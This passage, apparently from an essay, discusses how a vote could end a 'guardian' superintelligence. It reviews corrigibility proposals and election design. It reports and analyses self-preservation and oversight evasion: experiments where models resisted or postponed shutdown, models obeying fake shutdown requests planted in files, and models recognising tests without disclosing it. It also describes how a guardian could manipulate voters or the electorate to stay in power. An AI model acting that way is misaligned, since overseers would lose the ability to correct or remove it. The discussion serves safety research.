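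In the example, the guardian now gets a credit of 100 if it loses. If it stays silent, it gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100. Campaigning would give it 98 whether it wins or loses, so it stays silent.

Unfortunately, the guardian also has no reason to protect the vote. Suppose a faction plans to forge the result, and stopping it would lower the guardian's utility by 1. If the guardian does nothing, its utility is 100 whichever result the faction forges. If it intervenes, its utility is 99, so it leaves the forgers alone. It would also refuse to maintain the voting system if doing so lowered its utility by 0.1.

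Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent will not sacrifice any progress on its ordinary goals to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. In their example, an agent writes the control software for a fleet of heavy machinery. If making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes any extra effort, the agent will not do it.

Before the result, an indifferent agent acts exactly as if it believed that nobody would ever press the button. This is a particular problem for a guardian, because it would not train human epidemiologists to take over its work. The training would use resources and help only if the guardian were removed, and it plans as if that will not happen. If voters then removed it by mistake, nobody would be ready to replace it.

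Soares and colleagues also found that indifference can give the guardian a new reason to steer the vote. Suppose the next decade is equally likely to go well, which is worth 100 to the guardian, or badly, which is worth 40. If the vote doesn't depend on how the decade goes, the guardian expects 70. But if it can arrange to lose whenever the decade goes badly, voters keep it only in the good case. It then expects 100 from staying, and the correction gives it 100 after a defeat as well. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, because the guardian acts as if committing to shut down after bad luck could prevent the bad luck.

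*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a partial repair called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent evaluates each plan both in a world where it receives the shutdown instruction and in one where it does not, and it ignores any effect the plan has on which world comes about. Suppose the guardian gives a fixed weight of 30 percent to losing the vote, and that preparing a handover reduces its utility by 1 in either world but adds 20 if it is shut down. Preparing gains 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5, so it prepares. Campaigning would reduce its utility by 2 and change nothing else that the guardian counts, so it does not campaign.

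This version would also avoid building machines that ignore the result. But it takes the result as given, so it treats a forged result the same as an honest one. Carey and Everitt also point out that it has no incentive to keep people properly informed. The designers could make protecting the ballot one of the guardian's ordinary duties. The guardian would then care how the vote was run and would have to decide which conduct was fraud and which was ordinary politics, giving it an opportunity to steer the vote. It seems safer to have people protect the count.

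Voters also cannot hide their plans from the guardian, because billions of people cannot debate a referendum in private. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) recommends that a committee overseeing a powerful AI be able to meet in private. A member who suspects that the system is misaligned may be reluctant to propose a shutdown if the proposal could fail and the system could then make shutdown harder. As a backup, Critch and Krueger suggest designing the system so that its behaviour does not depend on private deliberations even if it learns of them. A mandate could apply the same rule to opinion polls about the vote to end the guardian. The guardian could still respond to people's complaints, but it would have to govern in the same way whether 20 percent or 60 percent of them wanted it gone.

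### Uncertainty about what people want

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a machine tries to satisfy a person's wishes without knowing exactly what they are, and the person can switch it off. Because the person knows more about those wishes, an attempt to switch the machine off is evidence that continuing would be bad, so the machine does better by allowing it. According to Carey and Everitt, this result holds if the person gives optimal instructions. It can fail if the person is less rational, or if the machine begins with inaccurate beliefs about what people might want.

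A guardian's version of the game shows how easily those conditions can fail. Suppose the guardian thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its staying is good for people, with a value of 100, and a 20 percent chance that it is bad, with a value of −300. Leaving has a value of 0. If the guardian stays on its own judgment, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If it obeys voters who are right 90 percent of the time, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 66, so it obeys.

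If the guardian is instead 99 percent sure that staying is good, relying on its own judgment is worth 96 and obeying the same voters is worth about 89, so it overrides them. It would obey only if voters were right more than 97 percent of the time. A confident guardian would therefore ignore even a fairly capable electorate, and if its confidence came from a mistake in its goals, it would ignore voters just when they were needed. Soares and colleagues give a crude example of an agent that must maximize people's internal satisfaction. It may be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

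Thorstad is more optimistic about requests. His dog wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep running may prefer to stop once people ask it to, either because it cares about their wishes or because the request is a credible warning of catastrophe. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out this change in preference, and that anyone who expects an agent to ignore an emphatic warning needs further assumptions about how confused or indifferent to people it will be.

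Treating a vote as evidence is reasonable for an agent whose overseers know something it doesn't. In a referendum, though, the guardian may know more than the voters. In the earlier case of a wrongful ending, voters had never heard of the virus attempts the guardian had stopped, so it could attribute the whole result to their ignorance and learn nothing from it. A guardian that obeyed votes only as evidence would in practice rule by its own prediction of what voters would consent to. The mandate therefore has to require it to treat the result as a command.

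### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. The guardian could prefer a good five-year term to a bad one, and likewise for ten-year terms, but it would have no preference between five years and ten. This differs from indifference, in which two options have equal value, so a small bonus to one decides between them. If someone has no preference between two careers, raising one salary by a dollar usually does not make them prefer that career.

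In the example, campaigning leaves the guardian worse off by 2 for either length of term, whether it wins or loses the vote. A guardian with these preferences therefore has no reason to campaign, and the designers do not have to calculate any compensation.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in this way. The agents collected coins in a small grid, where pressing a button gave them more time. After training, they chose about equally between short and long runs and collected nearly as many coins as possible in either case. Thorstad objects that such an agent presses the button only about half the time even when pressing it would let it collect far more coins, so its loss grows without limit as more coins become available. He compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail.

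For a guardian, the problem is worse than lost coins. Terrorists who destroyed its data centres would also shorten its rule, and people would want it to resist them. If it has no preference about how long it rules, it needs some other reason to defend itself, and that reason must not lead it to resist a vote. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with uncertainty about human wishes. It treats the shutdown instruction as a separate part of each option and requires that the agent's preferences about outcomes not depend on that instruction. Such a guardian would still need a way to tell an instruction from an attack.

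### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define a standard that covers the voters as well as the machine. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If people request shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that people request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
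- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down never leaves people worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline of 0.

They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value for people of at least 0. Each condition is hard to meet when the people are an electorate. Voters who always voted to end the guardian would be vigilant without knowing anything, but they would never have a guardian. To keep a good guardian and end a bad one, voters need reliable information about what it will do. Rost's argument that people cannot judge a superintelligence implies that voters cannot be vigilant in this way.

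Caution closes a loophole in which a guardian obeys every vote but people can't safely vote it out. Suppose that life under a bad guardian is worth −50 and that its sudden departure would be worth −80, because after 30 years nobody else can detect an engineered plague. Vigilant voters would keep it even though it is bad. A guardian could create this trap without any bad intent, by doing its job so well that human institutions decay. Critch and Krueger make a related argument against building any AI whose surprise shutdown would cause widespread harm, partly because someone who gained access to the switch could threaten to use it. A cautious guardian would have to keep people able to live without it from its first year.

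The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Vigilant people would not shut it down, because they benefit overall. A guardian could meet all three conditions while influencing people's politics on every subject except its own removal.

Carey and Everitt's work also helps distinguish a vote from predicted consent. They call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever people would be better off without it, whatever those people request. One example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still stops when it should. If the user's values change so that they simply want to be obeyed, the chatbot obstructs them. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance continues to serve people after such a change, provided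 the change does not make them less vigilant.

Nobody yet knows how to build an instructable agent reliably. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that imposes the three conditions as constraints. But two of them, vigilance and caution, refer to what is really good for people, and designers who could specify that would have much less need for an off switch. They suggest approximations, such as using AI advisers to debate the merits of a plan and training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. They also consider who should give the instructions, since individual users may make harmful requests. It may be better for a system to answer to a democratic process, although a democracy can make harmful requests too.

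### May the guardian tell voters that it has become dangerous?

Thornley's version forbids the agent from causing the button to be pressed, as well as from preventing it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) proposes nearly the opposite, an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge the worry that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that the problem is not so serious. It would be serious for a guardian that only voters could remove, because the guardian could easily lose a referendum by governing badly.

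Thorstad's restatement of the problem drops the ban on causing a shutdown request but keeps the ban on preventing one. He argues that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe does nothing wrong by encouraging people to stop it. He also allows any kind of shutdown request, not just a button press, and lets the right behaviour depend on the circumstances. Both changes suit a referendum.

Suppose the guardian discovers in year 12 that the system it uses to identify threats has a fault it cannot repair. Under a strict ban on influencing the vote, it would have to keep quiet, since the news would make voters more likely to end its rule. It should be allowed to tell them, because it may be the only one who knows.

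Letting the guardian campaign freely for its own removal would also be dangerous. A false alarm could cause a wrongful ending. The guardian could also use the prospect of its departure to win other arguments, for example by telling people to either let it close a class of laboratories or vote it out. A mandate could require the guardian to report specified kinds of fault to human inspectors, who would check and publish the report, and could forbid the guardian to tell voters what to conclude. This duty would have to be part of its ordinary goals, because an indifferent guardian would not accept even a small loss to warn anyone. An absence of reports should not reassure voters much, since a guardian that conceals its faults or cannot recognize them would not report them.

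### What counts as a vote to end it

Tests of current models already show why an agent has to be able to identify a genuine instruction. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software work sessions and tested how seven models responded. In one set of tests, the models could not check who had sent a request. The researchers also hid fake requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, where the right response was to keep working.

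| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most of the models that obeyed genuine requests were also easy to stop with fake ones. When the researchers gave the models a tool for checking digital signatures, the share of genuine requests that Qwen did not obey fell from 47.5 to 11.7 percent on the same tasks, and Fable 5's share fell from 23 percent to zero. A guardian that could not authenticate a result would likewise risk ignoring a real vote or obeying a forged one.

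The mandate should end the guardian's rule on an event that the guardian can check without having to interpret it, such as electoral authorities signing a declaration. The guardian would then only have to check the signatures. If its rule ended whenever "the people reject it", the guardian would have to decide whether 52 percent on a low turnout amounted to rejection, and it would be judging its own case.

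The number of signatures required affects both how often a genuine result is blocked and how often a false one gets through. Critch and Krueger note that a shutdown command could require agreement from every stakeholder or from only one. Suppose nine authorities hold keys. Each has a 5 percent chance of failing to sign a genuine result and a 1 percent chance of signing a false one, and their failures are independent. If all nine must sign, a genuine result gets through only 63 percent of the time. If any one signature is enough, a false result gets through about 9 percent of the time. If five must sign, each error happens less than once in 10,000 votes. Pressure on all nine at once would make those odds much worse.

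The instruction also has to be clear. Thorstad reports an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models, partway through a list of math problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in the models it tested by telling them exactly how to comply, so at least some of the apparent defiance came from confusion about which instruction took priority.

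An AI can delay its shutdown even when it is not confused about it. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because it had finished its task but not submitted the work. A guardian will always have unfinished work, since it will always be investigating some plot or outbreak. The mandate should say that a declaration takes effect on a stated date regardless of what the guardian is doing, and list the only tasks it may complete.

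It also has to define "ended". Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent told to shut down while constructing a building should drop its heavy machinery at once, which could hurt people nearby, or spend days taking the structure down, which requires part of the agent to keep running. For a guardian, the definition should cover its copies, its successors and any system working for it. If anyone disputes whether a declaration is valid, a human court should decide. A superintelligence with a strong motive to find a gap in the definition may find one even if the wording is careful, so the definition can only supplement a design that removes the motive.

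### What a rehearsal would prove

People would want to practise before relying on any of this. A rehearsal could test whether the keys work, whether the guardian's subordinate systems stop, and, as a direct test of caution, whether human agencies can take over its laboratories and sensors.

The guardian may know that it is in a rehearsal, which makes its obedience there much weaker evidence that it would obey a real vote. Current models can often recognize a test but seldom say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in British government tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

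Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the guardian is bad, that a good one always passes a rehearsal, and that a bad one passes when it suspects a test and fails otherwise. If a bad guardian suspects a test 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the guardian is bad from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If it suspects a test 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 8 percent. A superintelligence would probably recognize more of its tests than that, and at 99 percent a pass would lower the probability only to about 9.9 percent.

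Biyani and colleagues made their tests harder to recognize by building some of them from real conversations between developers and AI systems. Two other models scored how much each test looked like an evaluation. These tests averaged 0.79, against 0.95 or more for tests built from standard benchmarks, while genuine conversations scored 0.81. A test referendum would be much harder to disguise, because the guardian can see whether billions of people have voted, and an unannounced rehearsal would require officials to deceive the voters as well.

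Their tests also begin when the shutdown request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would score as fully compliant. A rehearsed declaration likewise would not show how the guardian would behave during the campaign before a real vote.

A partial handover would be more informative. The guardian could give up its powers over one region for a year, knowing exactly what was at stake, so the exercise would not depend on fooling it. A bad guardian might still give up one region to keep the rest, but people would at least find out whether they could manage without it.

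## Who may vote

Someone must decide whose votes count before electoral authorities can sign a result, and a vote cannot settle that question. Suppose a village of 100 adults and 20 teenagers wants to decide whether teenagers may vote. The adults oppose it by 55 to 45, and all the teenagers favour it. The proposal fails if only adults vote, but passes by 65 to 55 if all 120 villagers do. Each electorate would confirm its own membership, and a vote to choose between the two would also need an electorate.

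Political theorists call the question of who may vote the boundary problem. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) takes the problem from Frederick Whelan, who concluded that democracy cannot decide who belongs to the voting group, because it presupposes that the group already exists. The rule for who may vote in the referendum therefore has to rest on a principle that does not itself come from a vote.

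### All affected and all subjected

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that this must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most decisions is nearly everyone in the world. The electorate can't be limited to those actually affected, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. A worldwide electorate is hard to accept for a country's tax law, but easier to accept for a referendum on a guardian superintelligence, because keeping or ending it would affect everyone.

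Abizadeh relies on a narrower principle, that everyone a government subjects to coercion should have a say. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Abizadeh holds that people run their own lives only if they are independent of another's will. Coercion always invades that independence, even when a master allows a slave an adequate range of good options. A government may still coerce people, but only if they can take part, as free and equal persons, in deciding how. The laws of an enlightened autocrat fail this test even if they are just.

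Abizadeh applied the principle to border controls, arguing that states owe foreigners a say in them because states use fences and police dogs against foreigners too. David Miller denied that immigration controls are coercive, and Abizadeh replied in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). That dispute would not need to be resolved for a guardian, because it would forcibly stop anyone on Earth who tried to build a plague. Everyone would live under the threat of its force, so both principles would give everyone a vote.

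Abizadeh also offers a solution to the boundary problem. If no "people" exists before politics, the electorate is in principle unbounded, and anyone who draws a line must justify it to those it excludes. Applied to the mandate, this means that everyone starts on the roll and whoever wants to remove a group must justify doing so. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) likewise would not limit who may vote in an ideal world, although he would limit what they may vote on.

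### Children and people not yet born

A guardian affects and coerces children as much as adults, and children will probably live with the result longest. The case for excluding them from the vote is that a young child cannot weigh the evidence and would mostly vote as a parent, a teacher or the guardian's own tutoring software suggested. An age requirement is also easier to defend than most exclusions because everyone outgrows it. But that defence assumes there will be another vote. If voters end the guardian and nobody can bring it back, the children excluded from that vote will never have a say in the decision.

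Lowering the voting age, perhaps to 16, seems a better compromise than letting parents cast votes for their children, since it admits many more people who can follow the argument. If parents voted for their children, a couple with six children would have eight votes, and a guardian that encouraged births in friendly regions would gain votes at once instead of 18 years later.

People not yet born have a claim to a vote only under the all-affected principle, because nobody can coerce a person who does not exist. Their claim is large because they will vastly outnumber the living if humanity survives, and they stand to lose everything if wrongly ending the guardian leads to extinction. They would also spend their whole lives under the guardian if nobody managed to remove it. Trustees could vote for them, but if the trustees had votes in proportion to the people they represented, they would decide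 every referendum. Whoever appointed the trustees would then control the outcome, and if the guardian appointed them, its rule would again rest on predicted consent.

Future people are also not a fixed group. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) mentions that a present choice can change which people come to exist, so the result of the vote would partly determine who should have had a vote in it. The mandate can protect future people more directly, for instance by requiring the guardian to keep human institutions able to replace it, so that future people can vote once they are alive and old enough.

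### People who depend on the guardian and people who refuse it

Some people might die without the guardian's support, such as patients whose artificial organs only it can maintain. They have more at stake than anyone, which is a strong reason to include them. The argument against including them is that they would be voting on their own survival, whatever they thought of the guardian, and could easily decide the result. Suppose that 200 million of 8 billion voters depend on the guardian to stay alive, and all of them vote to keep it. If the other 7.8 billion vote to end it by 51 to 49 percent, only 49.7 percent of all voters have chosen to end it, and the guardian stays.

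Excluding these patients would still be wrong, because it would let everyone else vote to let them die. It would be better if their survival didn't depend on the result. Human agencies would need to learn to maintain the organs, and the supply would have to be guaranteed after the guardian's rule ended. The patients could then judge the guardian as other people do. Until such a guarantee exists, their votes are a fair warning that ending the guardian's rule would kill people.

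Other communities might refuse the guardian's services. Members of a religious settlement that turned down its medicine, robots and money would still get a vote under the coercion principle, because the guardian would still watch their buildings for weapons and break down the door if it found one. It would also protect them against plagues whether they wanted it to or not, so they too would suffer the main harm of a wrongful ending. An opponent of giving them votes could argue that they have opted out and would lose less than their neighbours if the services stopped, but the services are the only part they can refuse.

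### Digital minds

A digital mind is one that runs on a computer, whether it began as a copy of a human brain or as an AI of some other design. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively says that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree. It also suggests that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. A digital mind with the inner life of a human adult, living under the guardian's rules, would therefore have a strong claim to vote.

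The main argument against equal votes is that people can copy software. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Society would soon restrict the practice because it would otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Similarly, if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

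A forum reply, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, argues that some of these propositions are too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its concepts do not fit. This complaint has some force when applied to voting, because it is unclear whether two copies of a person who merge their memories every night are one voter or two.

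Allowing minds made by the guardian to vote raises a further difficulty, because the guardian could build them to be content with its rule rather than having to persuade them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent does not reliably protect a mind's interests when someone has engineered the consent. Yet Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that humans could secure their own future by creating "a supermajority of high-welfare digital minds" motivated to uphold an arrangement that protects them. A guardian could use the same method to make itself permanent, and might sincerely believe that doing so protected humanity.

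### Changing the result by changing the electorate

Suppose 8 billion people may vote and 60 percent of them, or 4.8 billion, want to end the guardian's rule. Before the vote, 2 billion new voters join the roll, and all of them favour keeping it. The share for ending it falls to 4.8 out of 10 billion, or 48 percent, so the guardian stays even though nobody has changed their mind.

The guardian needs only enough new voters to cancel its opponents' lead, which here is 1.6 billion. Removing 1.6 billion opponents from the roll would also produce a tie. In general, if N people may vote, a share e of them want to end the guardian's rule, and the mandate requires a share t, the number of new supporters that brings the vote down to the threshold is

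N × (e/t − 1).

With the mandate's threshold t at 50 percent, this gives 1.6 billion. At 55 percent, it gives only about 730 million, so a higher threshold makes this kind of manipulation easier.

A guardian could shift the electorate in its favor without creating digital minds, and even without planning to. It could subsidize births where it is popular, or let voter registration offices deteriorate where it is not. If it extended life, as Goertzel's nanny is supposed to, and older people remembered the dangers before its rule, their survival alone would add to its support. A ban on campaigning would not prevent any of this.

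### New Caledonia's restricted roll

The simplest defence is to close the roll on a set date. New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, has tried this. Representatives of the local population had worried that recent arrivals without strong ties to the territory would vote in large numbers and swing the results. Under the Nouméa Accord of 1998, part of a process that led to three votes on independence, the territory has a general roll for national, European and municipal elections, a special roll for independence votes, and another for provincial elections, which also determine who sits in Congress, the territory's legislature.

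Bruno Py, a law lecturer who began working at the university in Nouméa in 1995, could not vote for New Caledonia's Congress in 1999 because he had not lived there for ten years. In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the rule had a legitimate aim but had doubts about its length. European human rights authorities had earlier allowed a four-year requirement in an Italian region. The court said the ten-year requirement "might appear disproportionate" because it covered two terms of Congress, whose laws bound Py and could carry prison sentences of up to ten years.

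The judges nevertheless found unanimously that France had not violated Py's right to vote, because of what European human rights law calls "local requirements". New Caledonia was in a transitional phase on the way to self-determination, and the residence rule had helped calm a bloody conflict. The case did not concern the independence votes, but the judgment quotes the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which in 2002 accepted residence requirements of 10 and 20 years for those votes. The Committee accepted them only for ballots in a process of self-determination.

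A vote to end a guardian resembles an act of self-determination, so some of this reasoning could apply to a mandate. However, Py could still vote in French national elections, while a person left off a worldwide roll has no other government to vote for. A residence requirement also means little when the guardian rules everywhere. Finally, under the rule before the court, a resident could qualify by waiting.

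New Caledonia's roll later became harder to join. The restrictions began as a "transitory" measure, according to RNZ (2025), but a constitutional amendment in 2007 confirmed a freeze that, broadly, admitted only voters who had arrived before 1998 or whose parents had. The restrictions shut 7.46 percent of general voters out of provincial elections in 1999 and 19.28 percent in 2023, according to Canayer's (2026) report for the French Senate, *Proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs dans le corps électoral*. Many of those excluded had been born in the territory.

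When France moved to widen New Caledonia's electoral roll in May 2024, the riots that followed caused 14 deaths and more than 2 billion euros of damage, according to Decloitre (2026), in *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia's electoral roll*. The pro-independence deputy Emmanuel Tjibaou argued in a committee debate in the Assemblée nationale that prudence and dialogue could have prevented the violence, and that agreement on a wider roll was possible.

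A narrower reform passed in May 2026 added people born in the territory to the electoral roll. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026) puts their number at 10,519. Parliament refused to add about 1,700 spouses of qualified voters. According to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026), the final roll had 192,584 names. That was about 12 percent fewer than the general roll had in April.

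If the voter roll closed at the guardian's launch with a voting age of 18, nobody under 68 could vote after 50 years. After a century, almost no voters would be left or, if people lived much longer by then, the founding generation would decide for everyone born since. Closing the roll a year or two before each vote would prevent a last-minute flood of new voters while excluding few people, but a guardian that expects to rule for 200 years could start adding voters earlier. If the founders want a longer freeze, the mandate should set dates and conditions for widening the roll, because people who benefit from a closed roll may resist opening it later.

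### Rules for copied and manufactured minds

An 18-year waiting period would treat a digital mind somewhat like a child. But Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through 18,000 subjective years before its first vote. They also expect owners might routinely delete old minds and replace them with newer versions, in which case most would never qualify. The guardian could still get around the waiting period by creating its supporters 18 years before the referendum.

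Shulman and Bostrom mention another remedy, in which the creator of copies shares a single vote with them. If one person makes 999 copies, each of the thousand has a thousandth of a vote, so copying adds no voting power. The rule becomes less fair as the copies lead separate lives. After 30 years they may disagree about everything, and each would still have a thousandth of a neighbour's influence because of how it came into existence. The rule would be very effective against the guardian, though, because if the guardian has no vote, the minds it makes have no vote to share.

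The mandate could instead cap the combined weight of all digital votes, perhaps at 10 percent of the total. The 2 billion new voters in the example would then count as about 890 million, and the share for ending the guardian's rule would be 54 percent instead of 48. If all digital voters backed the guardian, they could still keep it in power when as many as 55.6 percent of humans wanted to end its rule. The cap would also apply to minds that nobody had manufactured for political purposes, such as a dying person's only upload.

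Excluding every being the guardian made would protect the referendum best, but it would probably also be the most unjust option. These beings did not choose their maker, and if moral status does not depend on origin, the rule could turn billions of persons into a permanent lower caste. Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and they allow that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication. It would also be hard to decide which beings count as made by the guardian. The guardian might have assisted a human pregnancy, repaired a damaged brain, or designed a mind that a private company then built.

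The mandate could avoid most of this by forbidding the guardian to create, or help others create, minds with a plausible claim to vote. The guardian could use only systems without such a claim as tools, which assumes that someone can tell the difference. The rule would also prevent any good lives those minds might have had, at least while the guardian ruled. If the guardian broke the rule, the resulting minds should have every legal protection except a vote on whether it stays in power. Human courts, not the guardian, would have to decide which minds the rule covers.

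### One majority or two

The mandate must also specify whether only the worldwide total counts. In Switzerland and Australia, a national majority is not enough to amend the constitution. A Swiss amendment needs a majority of both voters and cantons, and an Australian one needs a majority of voters nationwide and in at least four of the six states. In 2020 a Swiss proposal on companies' liability for abuses abroad won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. In 1977 an Australian proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament at the same time won 62 percent but failed because only three states approved it.

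Imagine a world of five countries, one with 5 billion voters and four with 750 million each.

| | Voters | Share voting to end the guardian's rule | Votes to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 5 billion | 70% | 3.5 billion |
| Four small countries together | 3 billion | 40% in each | 1.2 billion |
| World | 8 billion | 59% | 4.7 billion |

A single world majority ends the guardian's rule, but a double majority keeps it because four of the five countries voted to keep it. The argument for the double majority is that one populous country should not be able to strip the other four of protection they want. Abizadeh's standard gives this argument some support, since it rules out direct majority voting in which an entrenched majority imposes its will on an entrenched minority.

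Requiring a majority of countries as well as a majority of people would give small countries disproportionate weight. The less populous half of the United Nations' 193 members hold less than 5 percent of the world's people. Bare majorities in the 97 least populous countries, together less than 3 percent of humanity, could keep a guardian that everyone else wanted to remove. A guardian trying to avoid removal could concentrate its favours on those countries. The mandate would also have to specify a fixed list of countries, since splitting a country that supported the guardian in two would give it another vote in the count of countries.

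Governments might still insist on a double majority. In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) notes that many people picture global democracy as one person, one vote, for example in a second United Nations chamber apportioned by population, and that others dismiss this as wildly unrealistic. He replies that such reforms came very late within countries too, and that limits on the sovereign's arbitrary power were among the early steps. By that reasoning, a vote with an unequal franchise may be worth having if the alternative is no vote. But a double majority would make the guardian harder to end as well as protecting small countries, and a single count with equal votes better fits the case for equal standing.

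### Letting regions leave

The five countries could also decide separately. The large one would then leave the guardian's rule and the other four would stay under it. In total, 5.3 billion people would get what they voted for, compared with 4.7 billion if the guardian's rule ended everywhere and 3.3 billion if it continued everywhere.

Regional exit would also disperse power. Abizadeh discusses the liberal argument that a local tyranny is less terrifying than a global one, because other countries may help to change it and may offer refuge. Refuge requires borders that people can cross. Regional exit would also let people see how a region fared without the guardian. That would supply part of the comparison that Rost found missing from a guardian's track record, though the guardian next door would still affect the region.

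But a virus built in the region that left would kill people everywhere, so the other four countries would have a claim, on the all-affected principle, to vote on the exit itself. That brings back the single world decision. If the guardian kept the right to inspect laboratories in the departed region and close them by force, the region's neighbours would be safer, but its people would still live under the guardian's coercion and should keep their votes on whether the guardian stays. Exit would work better for tasks with mostly local effects, such as running hospitals or managing a power grid. A region could take those back by its own majority, provided that residents who preferred the guardian's services could move to a place that had kept them.

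## Choosing the majority and the quorum

The mandate must specify who may vote and how many votes end the guardian's rule. The choice of what happens when neither side gets enough votes has the largest effect.

### When neither side gets enough votes

Suppose there are 100 eligible voters, and the side that has to act needs at least 40 votes and more votes than the other side. The guardian's opponents have to act in a vote to end the guardian, and its supporters have to act in a vote to renew it.

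| Votes to end | Votes to keep | Stay home | Under an ending vote | Under a renewal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25 | 30 | Guardian leaves | Guardian leaves |
| 38 | 27 | 35 | Guardian stays | Guardian leaves |
| 27 | 38 | 35 | Guardian stays | Guardian leaves |
| 25 | 45 | 30 | Guardian stays | Guardian stays |

In the second row, the guardian survives an ending vote even though voters rejected it by 38 to 27. In the third, a renewal vote removes the guardian even though voters supported it by the same margin. Because the defaults differ, low turnout keeps the guardian in place under an ending vote, but under a renewal vote its supporters have to bring people to the polls every time.

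Another body could also decide the question if the referendum fails. *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness* describes Dutch local referendums in which the city council votes on the issue if the referendum is invalid. For a guardian, a citizens' assembly could hold that second vote, although anyone who expected a more favorable result from the assembly would then have a reason to make the referendum fail.

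### What is special about a simple majority

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains the two that matter most here. *Anonymity* means the rule treats all voters alike, and *neutrality* means it treats both options alike, so that reversing every ballot reverses the result. The other two are that the rule always gives an answer, which may be a tie, and that one voter who changes sides can break a tie.

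A 60 percent threshold for ending the guardian's rule is anonymous (it treats all voters alike) but not neutral (it favors keeping the guardian). If 55 percent vote to end the guardian's rule, the guardian stays. If every voter then switches sides, 45 percent vote to end it, and the guardian still stays.

In 1969, Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave another argument for simple majority. They asked which rule gives a person the best chance of getting the result they want, if they don't yet know which side they will be on. Suppose that five people vote and each is equally likely to favour or oppose a change, independently of the others. Under simple majority, each person gets the result they want about 69 percent of the time. That falls to 62.5 percent if a change needs four votes out of five, and to 53 percent if it needs all five.

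The calculation treats losing in either direction as equally bad. Someone who thinks an engineered plague would be far worse than ten more years of inspections might sensibly accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for better protection against the plague. Giving up neutrality therefore requires a reason to think one error is worse than the other.

Supermajority rules favour the default, which is usually whatever already exists. In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Schwartzberg traces these rules to a search for an alternative to unanimity, and argues that they reduce the supposed risks of majority rule only by producing biased judgments. She told CMC Forum that they have blocked constitutional amendments she would have been very sorry to see, but also some she thinks would have been very beneficial, such as the US Equal Rights Amendment. In a renewal vote, the default is that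 the guardian leaves, so requiring 60 percent to renew it would favour its departure over the status quo.

### Setting the bar from the two errors

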